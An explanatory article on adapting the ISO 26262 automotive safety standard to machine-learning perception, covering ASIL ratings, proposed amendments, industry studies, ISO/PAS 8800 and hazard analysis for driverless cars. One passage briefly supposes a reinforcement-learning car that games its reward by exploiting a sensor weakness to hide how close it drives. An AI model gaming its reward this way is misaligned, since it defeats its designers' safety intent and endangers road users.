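# Adapting ISO 26262 to machine learning in autonomous driving: dataset requirements and hazard analysis

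## What ISO 26262 requires and how a learned component is built

ISO 26262, *Road vehicles – Functional safety*, is the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in series-production road vehicles. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published it in 2011 as the automotive version of IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, and revised it in December 2018. Functional safety means the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctions in these systems. The standard applies when a short circuit activates the brakes, for example, but not when a tyre wears out.

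Both editions assume that engineers write software from a specification and can read it afterwards. Many automated driving functions no longer fit that description. To detect pedestrians in a camera image, for example, developers train a model on labelled examples instead of writing rules. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) call the result an ML component and distinguish it from a programmed component, which is implemented in a programming language.

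The 2018 edition still applies. ISO reviewed its software part, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018), in 2024 and left it unchanged. A third edition is in draft. ISO put *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, on supporting processes, to a twelve-week ballot on 14 October 2026. According to UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), a blog post by the certification company, the third edition will not be published before 2027 and needs to cover artificial intelligence.

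### From the item down to the software, and back up

Under ISO 26262, engineers first define the item, the vehicle-level system or function they intend to make safe. They describe what it does, its boundaries and the other systems it interacts with. For an automated driving function, they also specify the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the function is designed to work. The ODD of a motorway driving function, for example, might be divided highways in daylight at up to 130 km/h.

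ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) covers this concept phase. The hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) follows the item definition. In it, analysts identify hazardous events, rate their risk and set safety goals to address them. A safety goal is a requirement on the whole vehicle and does not specify a technology. The functional safety concept then breaks each goal into functional requirements and assigns them to parts of a preliminary architecture.

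Part 4 of ISO 26262 (ISO, 2018) covers development at the system level. Engineers turn the functional requirements into technical safety requirements, which state how the system will meet them. They then divide the technical requirements between hardware and software. The software team designs an architecture, then the individual units, and writes the code.

Engineers draw this sequence as the left arm of a V, with the code at the bottom and testing going up the right arm. ISO lists the software steps as unit verification, integration and verification, and testing of the embedded software. Part 4 adds integration and testing of the item and, at the top, safety validation. Each test on the right checks the work against the specification at the same level on the left. For example, a unit test compares a unit with its design, and safety validation checks the finished vehicle against the safety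 goals. On the left arm, reviewers also verify each level against the one above it, so an assessor can trace a piece of code to the hazard that made it necessary.

For software, the standard relies more on following this process rigorously than on measuring reliability. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes the underlying principle that software developed with adequate rigour leaves an acceptable residual risk. How much rigour is adequate depends on the risk rating.

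### How severity, exposure and controllability give an ASIL

In the HARA, analysts combine each hazard with the driving situations in which it could occur. They assume the malfunction happens and rate the outcome on three scales. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (Becker, Arthur and Brewer, 2018) reproduces these scales from the standard.

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
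|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe and life-threatening injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
| 4 | – | High probability | – |

Exposure is the probability of being in the driving situation and does not depend on how often the electronics fail. Controllability is the ability of the people involved, especially the driver, to avoid the harm by reacting in time. This definition is hard to apply to a vehicle with no driver. Each scale also has a class 0, for cases such as a malfunction that injures nobody.

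The standard's table assigns an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) to every combination of classes from 1 upwards. Adding the three class numbers reproduces the table. A sum of 10, which requires S3, E4 and C3 together, gives ASIL D, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything less gives QM, for "quality management", and requires no safety measures under the standard. A potentially fatal hazard can therefore be rated ASIL A or QM if the situation is rare enough or drivers cope with it easily.

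A safety goal takes the highest ASIL found for its hazard in any situation, and the requirements derived from the goal inherit that ASIL. The ASIL determines which methods the standard recommends, and how strongly. Salay and colleagues give the example of independent parallel redundancy, an error-handling method in software architecture in which separate channels do the same job. The standard makes no recommendation about it at ASIL A or B, recommends it at C, and highly recommends it at D.

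### A conventional example: unintended braking

For the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Becker and colleagues applied the concept phase of ISO 26262's first edition to a generic hydraulic brake system with antilock, traction and stability control. They described 201 driving situations by speed, road surface, road geometry, manoeuvre, traffic and pedestrians, and rated nine hazards in those situations.

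One hazard was unintended deceleration, in which the vehicle slows more, or faster, than the driver or another vehicle system has commanded. It was rated ASIL D, so at least one situation must have scored S3, E4 and C3, which sum to 10. Unintended sideways motion during an evasive manoeuvre with heavy braking at high speed was rated only ASIL B. A crash there could also be fatal (S3) and the driver could do little about it (C3), but such manoeuvres are uncommon (E2), so the sum is 8.

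The safety goal reads "Prevent unintended vehicle deceleration under all vehicle operating conditions". Becker and colleagues did not specify how much deceleration counts, noting that some manufacturers set a threshold such as 0.2 g. They then looked for ways the system could violate the goal. For example, the control module might command too much pressure at the rear wheels because of a short circuit, corrupted firmware or a fault in the logic that arbitrates between competing braking requests.

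They derived requirements from such causes. The system must detect any single hardware fault in the control module that would violate a safety goal, and must mitigate it within the fault tolerant time interval, the time for which a fault can be present before a hazardous event occurs. They give typical values of 150 to 250 milliseconds. If an element without a backup fails, or both elements of a redundant pair fail, the system must switch off all electronic braking features, leave the driver with the mechanical brake, and light a red warning. Losing the electronics must not interfere with the mechanical brake. The work produced eight safety goals and 198 functional safety requirements.

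Even here, the rating involves judgement. For unintended acceleration, one analyst rated the controllability of a situation C2 and another rated it C3, which is enough to change the ASIL by one level, and they never agreed. The steps that follow from the rating are far more definite. For example, a test engineer can short a pin on a bench, time the response and compare it with the requirement.

### How developers make a supervised perception model

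To build a camera-based pedestrian detector, developers first collect data, usually by driving instrumented vehicles through the conditions of the ODD and recording camera images. Annotators then label the images, for example by drawing a box around every pedestrian. The detector learns from these labels as the correct answers, an approach called supervised learning.

The developers split the labelled images into a training set that the model learns from, a validation set for comparing versions of the model, and a test set that they hold back until the end. Consecutive frames from one drive look nearly alike, so a careful team keeps each drive within one set. Otherwise, near-copies of training images can end up in the test set and make the measured error too low.

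The model itself is generally a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers called weights. Write *f* for the network, *w* for its weights, *x* for an image and *y* for its label. A loss function ℓ measures how far the output *f*(*x*; *w*) lies from *y*. Training means searching for weights that make the average loss over the *n* training images small:

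(1/*n*) · [ℓ(*f*(*x*₁; *w*), *y*₁) + … + ℓ(*f*(*x*ₙ; *w*), *y*ₙ)]

An algorithm computes how to change each weight slightly to reduce the loss, makes the change, and repeats this over many passes through the data. Developers don't write any rules about legs, heads or clothing. During training, they watch the error on the validation set. When it starts to rise while the training loss is still falling, the network has begun to overfit, meaning it has picked up accidental details of the training images. The validation set also guides choices such as the size of the network and when to stop training. Because those choices adapt the model to the validation images, the final error figure has to come from the test set.

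That figure has at least two components, missed pedestrians and false detections. Developers can usually trade one for the other by changing the confidence at which the detector reports a pedestrian. In an emergency braking system, a false detection can cause the same hazard as in the previous example, a car braking for no reason, even if no hardware has failed.

The test error is an estimate that holds for conditions like those in the test set. Salay and colleagues caution that the training images are necessarily a small part of what a vehicle can encounter, and that dangerous situations may be under-represented because they are rare. They also describe training as unstable, because repeating it, even on the same data, can produce a network with a quite different internal structure, which makes it hard to reuse an earlier safety assessment.

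### Two assumptions that fail

The first thing a perception model lacks is a complete specification at every level of the V. Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, from the testing company TÜV SÜD and the supplier Bosch, made this argument in *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* in 2012, when the standard was a few months old. They started from the premise that every step down the V depends on some model of the world. To turn "no unintended braking" into a technical requirement, an engineer must already have decided what counts as an obstacle and how a sensor registers one.

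For antilock brakes and stability control, physics provides that model, and it is complete enough to derive a full specification. Airbags, by contrast, rely on a simplification in which a certain acceleration counts as an accident. In a case that reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice in 2009, a pothole had produced the same acceleration and set off the airbag, causing a crash. Still, engineers can examine such a simplification in advance and estimate how often it will be wrong.

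Object recognition offers no such model to examine. The developers have only samples, perhaps thousands of hours of driving labelled with the correct classifications, and these don't specify what the system should do with any other input. A learning algorithm fills this gap during development, after the engineers have made the main design decisions. Reviews and unit tests can then show that the algorithm works as designed and that the model handles the samples, but not that the system meets the safety goal. Spanfelner and colleagues remark that code-coverage rules would require a team to test every untrained neuron, which would confirm only that each one works as a neuron.

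The worked example is an emergency brake that relies on radar alone and must not fire unless a collision is unavoidable. A radar that cannot measure height may misidentify a drinks can or a drain cover as a car. The car then brakes even though the software meets its specification. A better sensor would prevent this error but not others, since nobody can list every object that resembles a vehicle to a given sensor.

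Salay and colleagues argue that rules can only partly specify how to recognise a pedestrian, because "pedestrian" is a human category that people need examples to understand. They still consider the top-level requirement, that the component identify pedestrians, complete and traceable to a hazard, and they accept that a team can write careful requirements for the data. The gap is between these two levels, where the standard expects a description of the behaviour itself.

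This is an argument from principle that the checks in the V put no limit on how often trained detectors fail, not evidence that they fail often. Spanfelner and colleagues therefore proposed accepting some residual risk and estimating it statistically, much as the standard already does for random hardware failures. They conceded that hardware engineers have accepted data on failures to work from, and that no comparable data existed for recognition errors.

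The second assumption is that a person can read the implementation. Inspections and walkthroughs rely on colleagues reading code to find faulty logic, which they cannot do with a table of weights. Salay and Czarnecki estimated how much is lost when each assumption fails. They took the verification and testing methods in the standard, counted a recommended method once and a highly recommended one twice, and calculated the share that remained usable. For readable software without a specification, the share was about half in each group. For unreadable software with a specification, it was 97% for testing and 26% for verification. The scores depend on their own judgement of which methods apply, and neither case describes a pedestrian detector, which is unreadable and also lacks a complete specification.

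### What ISO 21448 adds

Spanfelner and colleagues wanted the second edition of ISO 26262 to cover hazards that arise without any fault, but the 2018 text states that it "does not address the nominal performance" of electronic systems. Those hazards are covered by a separate standard, ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which ISO published in full in 2022. Its central concept is the functional insufficiency, a limit in a system's specification or performance that can lead to a hazard under certain conditions. These are called triggering conditions, such as low sun in the camera or the gully cover in front of the radar. ISO 21448 also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road. Both standards apply to the same vehicle. ISO 26262 covers a memory fault that corrupts the output of a pedestrian detector, while ISO 21448 covers a detector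 that runs without fault but misses a crouching child. The draft of ISO 21448 that Salay and Czarnecki examined in 2018 dealt with such limitations in the hazard analysis, the safety concept and vehicle-level testing, but had no counterpart to the detailed software requirements in Part 6 of ISO 26262. ISO did not address AI components directly until December 2024, when it published the specification ISO/PAS 8800.

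## Proposals for adapting ISO 26262 to machine learning

Researchers proposed ways to close this gap several years before ISO/PAS 8800 appeared. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki wanted to amend the software part of ISO 26262. A group at the certification company exida kept the existing text and worked out where machine learning fits into the documents the standard already requires, starting with the item definition. ISO wrote a separate specification for use alongside ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

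### Five places where machine learning affects the standard

Salay and colleagues went through the first edition of ISO 26262 and found five places where it should treat an ML component differently from other software. All five are in the hazard analysis or the software part.

They considered the definition of a hazard too narrow, because ISO 26262 ties it to a malfunction. A driver who overestimates a steering assistant may stop watching the road, and one who has relied on it for years may no longer have the skill to take over. Either can lead to a crash without any malfunction. They also looked at reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. A car that loses reward for driving too close to others might learn to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that the sensors do not register how close it is. They thought the existing definition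 covered this case, because the cause is a fault in the reward function.

Machine learning also introduces new faults, for example in the training set or the learning algorithm. These faults still cause incorrect outputs for some inputs, as most software faults do, so Salay and colleagues saw no need for a new kind of failure analysis. They recommended that the standard require tools for finding the new faults, such as a technique that traces misclassifications back to bad training data.

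They wanted to keep the existing specification rule for functions that engineers can specify completely, and to let the standard require conventional programming for those functions. For functions such as perception, the standard would accept a partial specification but require specifications and coverage measures for the training data. They thought better data alone was unlikely to make the error rate low enough at high ASILs, so they also called for fault-tolerant designs. They would allow machine learning in individual components but not as a single model that drives the car.

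The remaining problem is the list of software techniques in Part 6. Salay and colleagues counted 75, of which 34 apply to individual software units and the rest to the architecture. They sorted the 34 by whether a team could use them on an ML component. Some, such as testing at boundary values, carry over unchanged, mostly because they treat the component as a black box. Fault injection also works, since a tester can break links in a network or change its weights at random. Others, such as walkthroughs, need adapting. About 40%, such as a rule against using one variable name for two purposes, do not apply because they concern code.

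They proposed that the standard state the purpose of each technique. The rule about variable names exists to make code clearer, so the standard could instead ask for any accepted technique that increases clarity. This would remove the bias towards languages such as C, but it would make assessment harder. An assessor can check whether a programmer has reused a name, but deciding whether a technique is accepted requires a consensus, and in 2018 Salay and Czarnecki wrote that there was not yet one on most good practice in machine learning.

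### Scoring what remains of verification and testing

The same report is the source of the weighted scores for verification and testing mentioned earlier. For a group of methods and an ASIL *a*, the score is

*S*(*a*) = Σ *C*(*m*) · *R*(*m*, *a*) / Σ *R*(*m*, *a*)

Both sums run over the methods *m* in the group. *R* is the weight, 1 for a recommended method and 2 for a highly recommended one. *C* is 1 for a method that remains usable and 0 for one that does not. If a group has two highly recommended methods and one recommended method, and only one highly recommended method remains usable, the score is 2/5, or 0.4. Salay and Czarnecki averaged the scores over the four ASILs.

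| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

A missing specification lowers both scores, because many methods compare the software with a description of what it should do. Verification relies heavily on reading the implementation, while testing hardly does. The scores vary little between ASILs (standard deviation of at most 0.03).

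A perception model lacks both a complete specification and a readable implementation. Any method that needs neither also works when only one is missing, so the table implies that the combined score cannot exceed 0.26 for verification or 0.52 for testing. These scores measure how much of the standard's advice a team can still follow, not how many faults the remaining methods would find.

### Fifteen amended and new requirements

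Salay and Czarnecki went on to draft the changes. They amended three requirements of Part 6 and added twelve.

The first new requirement, MLIN1, applies before development starts. The team must assess whether a programmed component could acceptably meet the safety requirement, and if so must not use machine learning. MLIN1 allows machine learning for "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres", because nobody can fully specify a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki believe that engineers can precisely specify "Detect obstacles within 10 metres" and program it with suitable sensors and signal processing, so MLIN1 rules out machine learning for that task. If one component has both tasks, the team should consider splitting it.

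Sometimes a team can avoid machine learning by making the requirement stricter. For example, a car that brakes for every obstacle does not need to distinguish pedestrians from other obstacles. This approach does not work if a collision is unavoidable and the car has to choose which of two obstacles to hit. It also still depends on detecting obstacles correctly, and the radar described by Spanfelner and colleagues could mistake a drain cover for a car.

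The other requirements follow the order of development. One refers to the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

| Step | Requirement | What the team must do |
|---|---|---|
| Start | MLIN1 (new) | Use machine learning only where programming cannot acceptably do the job |
| Safety requirements | 6.4.1ML (amended) | Write the strongest partial specification possible, and requirements for the data |
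| Safety requirements | 6.4.8ML (amended) | Verify that these requirements adequately cover the possible inputs |
| Data | MLDS1 to MLDS3 (new) | Collect the data, verify them against their requirements and quantify the uncertainty in them |
| Choice of model | MLMS1 (new) | Choose the most interpretable type of model that can do the job, or justify another choice in the safety case |
| Choice of model | MLMS2 (new) | Prefer a type of model that supports the partial specification by design, if MLMS1 allows it |
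| Features | MLFS1 (new) | Show that every feature the model uses is causally related to its output |
| Training | MLTR1, MLTR2 (new) | Analyse whether the training procedure is adequate, and build the partial specification into it as far as possible |
| Validation | MLVT1, MLVT2 (new) | Specify how to split the data, and check how well the model generalises |
| Testing | 9.4.5ML (amended) | Ensure that any tests added to improve coverage meet the data requirements |
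| Testing | MLTE1 (new) | Establish why each test passed or failed |

The analysis under MLTR1 covers differences between training and real driving (such as a camera mounted at a different angle on the production car), changes in the world over time, whether the loss function reflects safety, and protection against overfitting.

MLFS1 excludes features that only happen to correlate with the right answer. The average brightness of an image, for example, might predict pedestrians in one dataset even though it has nothing to do with whether a pedestrian is there. The requirement is easier to apply to older methods, in which engineers choose the features by hand. A deep network learns its own features, so the team can check them only after training, using explanation techniques. MLTE1 also depends on such techniques.

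The existing requirement for unit testing may be harder to meet than any of the new ones. Unit tests under ISO 26262 must demonstrate the specified functionality. Salay and Czarnecki take this to mean that every failure on the test set is serious, whatever the ASIL, because programmers can correct any error on a known input. Trained models, however, almost always make some errors on their test sets. The standard tolerates a very low failure rate in hardware, where random failures are unavoidable, but makes no such allowance for software. Salay and Czarnecki would set a maximum error rate based on the safety requirement and its ASIL, and use the surrounding architecture to compensate if the model cannot meet it. They do not give any figures.

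### Partial specifications

The amended requirement 6.4.1ML depends on the idea of a partial specification, a formal constraint that every correct input and output must satisfy. Write *F* for the function that the component should compute and *x* for an input. The constraint then has two parts, a precondition and a postcondition:

for every *x*: if *x* satisfies the precondition, then *x* and *F*(*x*) together satisfy the postcondition

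A complete specification allows exactly one output for each permitted input. A partial one allows at least one and may leave several open.

Engineers can write necessary conditions and sufficient conditions for a binary detector, such as one that detects pedestrians. Being less than 8 feet (2.4 m) tall is a necessary condition for being a pedestrian, so the detector should reject anything taller. Having two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and in a standing posture, is a sufficient condition. A person in a wheelchair does not meet it but is still a pedestrian, and engineers leave such cases to the training data.

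Another kind of constraint is an invariant, which requires that a given change to the input not affect the output. In symbols, *F*(*g*(*x*)) = *F*(*x*), where *g* might add snow to an image. A team can therefore add snow to a labelled image, keep the label, and use the result for training or testing. Salay and Czarnecki also suggest using partial specifications to choose a model, add a term to the loss function, verify the trained model and check its outputs while the car is driving.

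Salay and Czarnecki acknowledge what they call the grounding problem. The sufficient condition defines a pedestrian in terms of legs, arms and heads, and nobody can completely specify those in pixels either. They suggest using a description closer to the image, such as a wire-frame model of the body, although such a model also has to learn partly from examples. They also say that the conditions hold "with high likelihood", so there can be exceptions. A mannequin in a shop window, for example, would meet the sufficient condition. A constraint with exceptions can still catch errors, but it cannot prove that a detector is correct.

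### Early evidence from practitioners in Sweden

Salay and colleagues did not try out their recommendations in a development project. The first reactions from industry came from Sweden, in *Automotive safety and machine learning* (Henriksson, Borg and Englund, 2018). *Automotive safety and machine learning* found that the standard highly recommends 27 of the 34 unit-level techniques at ASIL D. According to Salay and colleagues, seven of those 27 needed adapting. Henriksson and colleagues sent the seven to two functional safety experts for written comments, then interviewed one for 48 minutes and the other for 30.

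The interviewed experts suggested placing requirements on the training process and the design of the network, because trying to understand the connections inside a trained network seemed less useful. They would measure how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, which they considered more informative than checking whether tests had exercised every branch. They also wanted test methods that detect when a model is uncertain or outside the domain of its training data. These suggestions show what the experts find plausible, but two interviews are too few to show what the industry thinks.

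For *Safely Entering the Deep* (2019), Borg, Englund and colleagues held six workshops with industry partners, in a project that included Volvo Cars and the truck maker AB Volvo, and surveyed 49 practitioners in the summer of 2017. Twenty respondents worked mainly in the automotive industry and 14 in aerospace. Twenty-nine said that their organisations found it particularly difficult to verify and validate functions based on machine learning, and only 10 thought their organisations were well prepared. The survey used a convenience sample, and none of the respondents considered themselves experts in machine learning.

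The workshops produced a list of questions that ISO 26262 left open:

- Is a neural network a software unit or a larger component?
- Can a team treat misclassifications like hardware failures, and do the standard's target values for hardware then apply?
- What does complete test coverage mean for a network?
- Which measures of accuracy belong in the requirements?

Borg and colleagues also reviewed 64 papers on verifying safety-critical machine learning. None offered a solution to the problem of specifying requirements, on which Salay and Czarnecki had spent most of their effort. Borg and colleagues concluded that the gap probably needed new standards, because amending ISO 26262 step by step would not be enough. This conclusion is their own judgement, based on the workshops and the literature; the survey did not ask about it.

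### Starting from the item

Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2019), in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, argued against a dedicated standard for machine learning (ML). They said it would take a long time to negotiate and might contradict existing standards, whereas the car industry had used ISO 26262 since 2011. An ML component also runs on safety-related hardware and exchanges data with other safety-related software, so its developers have to work with ISO 26262 anyway.

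They also objected to dealing with machine learning only in the software part, because by the time the software team starts, other engineers have already chosen the sensors and computers. For instance, a design with two different neural networks may need two graphics processors, and a team that discovers this late may be unable to add the second.

Their proposal, which they revised in 2021, is a long table of work products, the documents and other results that ISO 26262 requires from each development step. The table lists what each affected work product in Parts 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8 should contain when the item uses machine learning. The example throughout is an automated lane-keeping system at SAE Level 3, which means that the car drives itself under certain conditions and the driver must take over on request.

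In Part 3, the item definition limits the ODD to a dry highway in daylight, without rain or snow, at up to 120 km/h. The hazard analysis identifies one hazard, incorrect lane detection caused by a limitation of the model, such as failure on a pattern it has not encountered before. The safety goal is to prevent lane departure. From this goal, Radlak and colleagues derive four functional requirements: the car must recognise new road scenes and send them to a server, and the developers must then update the model with the newly labelled scenes and send it back to the car.

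Part 4 adds an architecture in which two different algorithms detect the lane from separate cameras and a voting mechanism decides between them. The safety analysis finds that the two networks have a similar structure and were trained on the same data, so both are likely to fail on the same images. It recommends replacing one.

In Part 6, each work product covers the dataset as well as the model. Two annotators mark the lane boundaries in every image, pixel by pixel, and a third repeats a random 10%, a percentage that Radlak and colleagues say they chose arbitrarily. In an analysis of dependent failures, the team finds that someone had produced the second set of labels by shifting the first by a constant offset, so the second set was not an independent check. In the final software tests, the team discovers that the dataset contains no winter roads and that the runtime monitor, which checks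 the model while the car drives, cannot recognise winter conditions. The driver could switch the system on in snow, which is outside the ODD, because the monitor has to recognise snow to prevent this.

The remaining entries cover the period after release and the processes that support development. Under Part 7, the manufacturer monitors released vehicles for signs that the model is outdated. Under Part 8, it plans for regular model changes and assesses the training software as a tool that could introduce errors.

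The example shows where a team would record each kind of problem, and a test of accuracy alone could miss the shifted labels and missing winter roads. However, the design is inconsistent because the requirements call for two neural networks, while the software architecture combines one network with a conventional edge detector. The only hazard listed is a cause of lane departure, whereas a HARA would normally start from the behaviour of the vehicle. The example also gives no severity, exposure or controllability ratings and no ASIL.

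Radlak and colleagues admit that they have not validated the method. To do so, they would have to write the requirements first, then collect a matching dataset, develop the model and test it on the road. They believe even existing manufacturers could not do this without help from universities. They call their work a preliminary proposal, which machine learning engineers and safety authorities still need to review. The proposal does not include pass/fail criteria.

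Radlak and colleagues also report that, according to Salay and colleagues, 70% of the unit-level techniques that ISO 26262 highly recommends can carry over to machine learning, directly or with adaptation. But Salay and colleagues wrote that about 40% of unit-level techniques do not apply, "regardless of the degree of recommendation", which leaves about 60%. Their results for highly recommended techniques vary considerably between ASILs, so 70% may be right for some levels, but it is too high as a summary. Radlak and colleagues rightly add that neither figure measures how well the techniques deal with the new kinds of failure.

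### ISO/PAS 8800 as a companion

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), better known as ISO/PAS 8800, is a new 172-page document that builds on the existing standards. It is a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full international standard.

The document covers AI in series-production road vehicles, whether the AI performs a function itself or serves as a safety mechanism for another one. It concentrates on machine learning without going into particular methods such as deep neural networks. After the definitions, its clauses deal with these subjects:

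- conformity, and the relation to safety engineering for the whole vehicle (clauses 5 and 6)
- management of AI safety, with a reference life cycle (clause 7)
- assurance arguments (clause 8)
- derivation of safety requirements for the AI system (clause 9)
- choice of AI technology, architecture and development measures (clause 10)
- data, from the safety analysis of a dataset to its maintenance (clause 11)
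- verification, validation and safety analysis (clauses 12 and 13)
- measures during operation, including retraining and renewed approval (clause 14)
- confidence in development frameworks and tools (clause 15)

One of the eight annexes is a gap analysis of ISO 26262 for machine learning, the task that Salay and colleagues had begun seven years earlier. Another covers how to identify software units within a neural network, one of the open questions from the Swedish workshops.

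ISO/PAS 8800 divides the risks in the same way as the two older standards. It tailors or extends clauses of ISO 26262 for malfunctions of an AI system, and extends ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies, where the system works as built but is not good enough. For these insufficiencies it provides a causal model, which developers use to trace an error to its sources and to derive safety requirements and measures to reduce the risk. ISO/PAS 8800 also applies in some cases that ISO 21448 leaves out. ISO gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance, which ISO 21448 does not cover because no awareness of the surroundings is involved.

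ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis and risk assessment. Engineers carry these out for the whole vehicle under other standards and use the resulting safety requirements as input to ISO/PAS 8800. Its introduction states that detailed requirements for an acceptably low risk are not possible because AI has too many uses and is changing too quickly. Each project has to make its own argument that its system is safe enough.

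The three proposals suit different stages of a project. The amended Part 6 gives an assessor the most definite checklist, but it takes effect after engineers have made the main decisions about the vehicle. The mapping by Radlak and colleagues involves machine learning engineers from the start, which makes problems such as missing hardware easier to avoid. However, its table sets no minimum performance, so a team could complete every document and still have a poor lane detector. ISO/PAS 8800 covers more of the work after the hazard analysis than the other two and is the only one ISO has adopted, but it leaves the most to the judgement of the people who write and review the safety argument.

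Under all three proposals, both the data and the model's behaviour would need requirements. None specifies how many errors a perception model may make at a given ASIL, so a manufacturer and its assessor still have to agree on a limit for each product.

### Revisions under way

ISO gave ISO/PAS 8800 the status "to be revised" on 10 February 2026 and listed two successor projects that would have split it into parts. ISO has since abandoned both projects. The proposal for *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, on general requirements, ended on 16 March 2026. The 2024 edition remains in force.

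Two smaller projects began on 2 June 2026 in ISO's working group on safety and AI in road vehicles. The German standards body DIN lists them as *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. Both are to become ISO technical reports, which provide information but do not set requirements.

The third edition of ISO 26262 is further along, though its parts are at different stages. The ballot on Part 8 ends in early January 2027. DIN's *Road vehicles*, the project page for Part 2, lists that part as a draft international standard, the stage at which national bodies vote. DIN lists Part 3 and Part 6, the software part, as working drafts, which is an earlier stage. Part 3 is now titled "Product development at the item level" there instead of "Concept phase". DIN's entries are undated, so these drafts may have advanced since.

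ISO's project pages list second working drafts of ISO 26262 Parts 1 and 7. The comment period for Part 1 closed on 3 March 2026. The scope of the Part 1 draft still refers to hazards from malfunctioning behaviour and does not mention AI. If this wording survives, a detector that misses pedestrians without any fault will still fall under ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800. The wording does not settle how much the new Part 6 will cover ML components.

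A more ambitious project, an international standard for automotive AI safety, was announced in China in September 2026. The state broadcaster China Radio International reported in *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026) that the Standardization Administration of China had approved the start of work. Experts from China and the United States jointly lead the project, and others from Germany, France and Japan are taking part. The broadcaster gives no ISO number, so it is unclear whether the project is connected with the technical report on methods and metrics.

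The standard is meant to turn general principles into measurable criteria for automated driving. According to the broadcaster, it will cover how AI systems fail over their whole life cycle and set requirements for system architecture, model design, hardware and datasets. It will also cover diagnosis at several levels, redundancy and monitoring during operation. Large AI models are a particular concern because they are hard to interpret and their behaviour is uncertain.

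Li Bo, a lead researcher at China's automotive standards institute, said that automated driving may have at most one failure in 10,000 operating hours, a figure the earlier proposals lack. He said developers must divide this allowance among the AI subsystems and driving scenarios. If the system had five independent subsystems, any of which could cause it to fail, an equal split would allow each one failure in 50,000 hours. To show with 95% confidence that the whole system meets the target, a manufacturer would need about 30,000 hours of representative driving without a failure.

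Li's limit is hard to interpret until the standard defines a failure. For random hardware failures that violate an ASIL D safety goal, ISO 26262 sets a target of less than one per 100 million hours, which is 10,000 times stricter than Li's limit. The limit would be very lenient if it referred to failures of that kind, but it could be demanding if it also counted minor errors that other parts of the car correct.

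## Hazard analysis and risk assessment of the automated vehicle

The requirements for a trained model start from the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) of the whole vehicle, whichever of these proposals a manufacturer follows. ISO developed the HARA for cars with drivers. A driver can often prevent an accident after the electronics fail, which lowers the risk rating, and traffic statistics show how often drivers get into a given situation. But a driverless car has nobody to take over, and its software partly determines which situations it gets into.

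### A pedestrian at a crossing

If a driverless car approaching a crossing at 50 km/h fails to brake for a pedestrian already on it, the collision could kill the pedestrian, so the severity is S3. Controllability covers everyone involved, and it is C3 because nobody in the car is watching the road and the pedestrian has little time to jump clear. The ASIL then depends only on exposure, which here means how often the car encounters pedestrians on the road.

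| Exposure | Illustrative operating area | ASIL |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Motorways, where pedestrians are almost never on the road | A |
| E2 | Country roads with a few crossings | B |
| E3 | Outer suburbs | C |
| E4 | City centre | D |

A manufacturer that keeps its cars out of city centres can justify a lower ASIL because the cars meet fewer pedestrians. It must not get the same result by describing the situation more narrowly. A pedestrian in a dark coat crossing in the rain at night is much rarer than a pedestrian crossing the road. An analyst who rated many such narrow situations separately might give each one E2, and the ASIL would drop from D to B even though the car is no safer.

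In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case with a driver. A car is slowing down at 40 km/h near an urban junction when a malfunction causes unwanted drive force, while a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user is crossing 33 metres ahead. Safety engineers rated this S3, E4 and C1 (C1 because the driver has room to react), which gives ASIL B. Without a driver, C1 would become C3 and the ASIL would rise to D, unless the person crossing could get out of the way.

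Cars in which people and software share control fall between these two cases. Monkhouse held a workshop on such vehicles for a doctoral thesis, and one challenge raised there was the need to re-examine what controllability means when control is shared.

Braking hard for no reason mainly endangers the people in the vehicle behind. In town traffic, an analyst might rate this S2, because seat belts and car bodies protect people well in a rear-end collision. Another vehicle is usually following (E4), and its driver can normally brake in time (C2). These ratings add up to 8, which gives ASIL B. The rating could be higher on a motorway with a lorry close behind, and Becker and colleagues arrived at ASIL D for unintended braking.

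A design that reduces one of these hazards tends to increase the other, as with the confidence threshold of a detector. The system that Becker and colleagues analysed could switch off its electronics and leave the braking to a driver. A driverless car has no such fallback, but it can avoid some dilemmas by driving differently. *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an automatic emergency brake in a car with a pedestrian in front and a heavy truck behind. No obvious specification for the brake avoids both possible collisions. A car that plans its own driving can slow down earlier and may never need to brake that hard.

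### Hazards without a malfunction

These ratings assume a malfunction, because ISO 26262 defines hazards in terms of malfunctions. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses a person in a wheelchair because its training data included few wheelchair users. The processor works, the software has no bugs and the network computes its output correctly from its weights, so under a strict reading of the standard, the HARA would not cover the missed detection.

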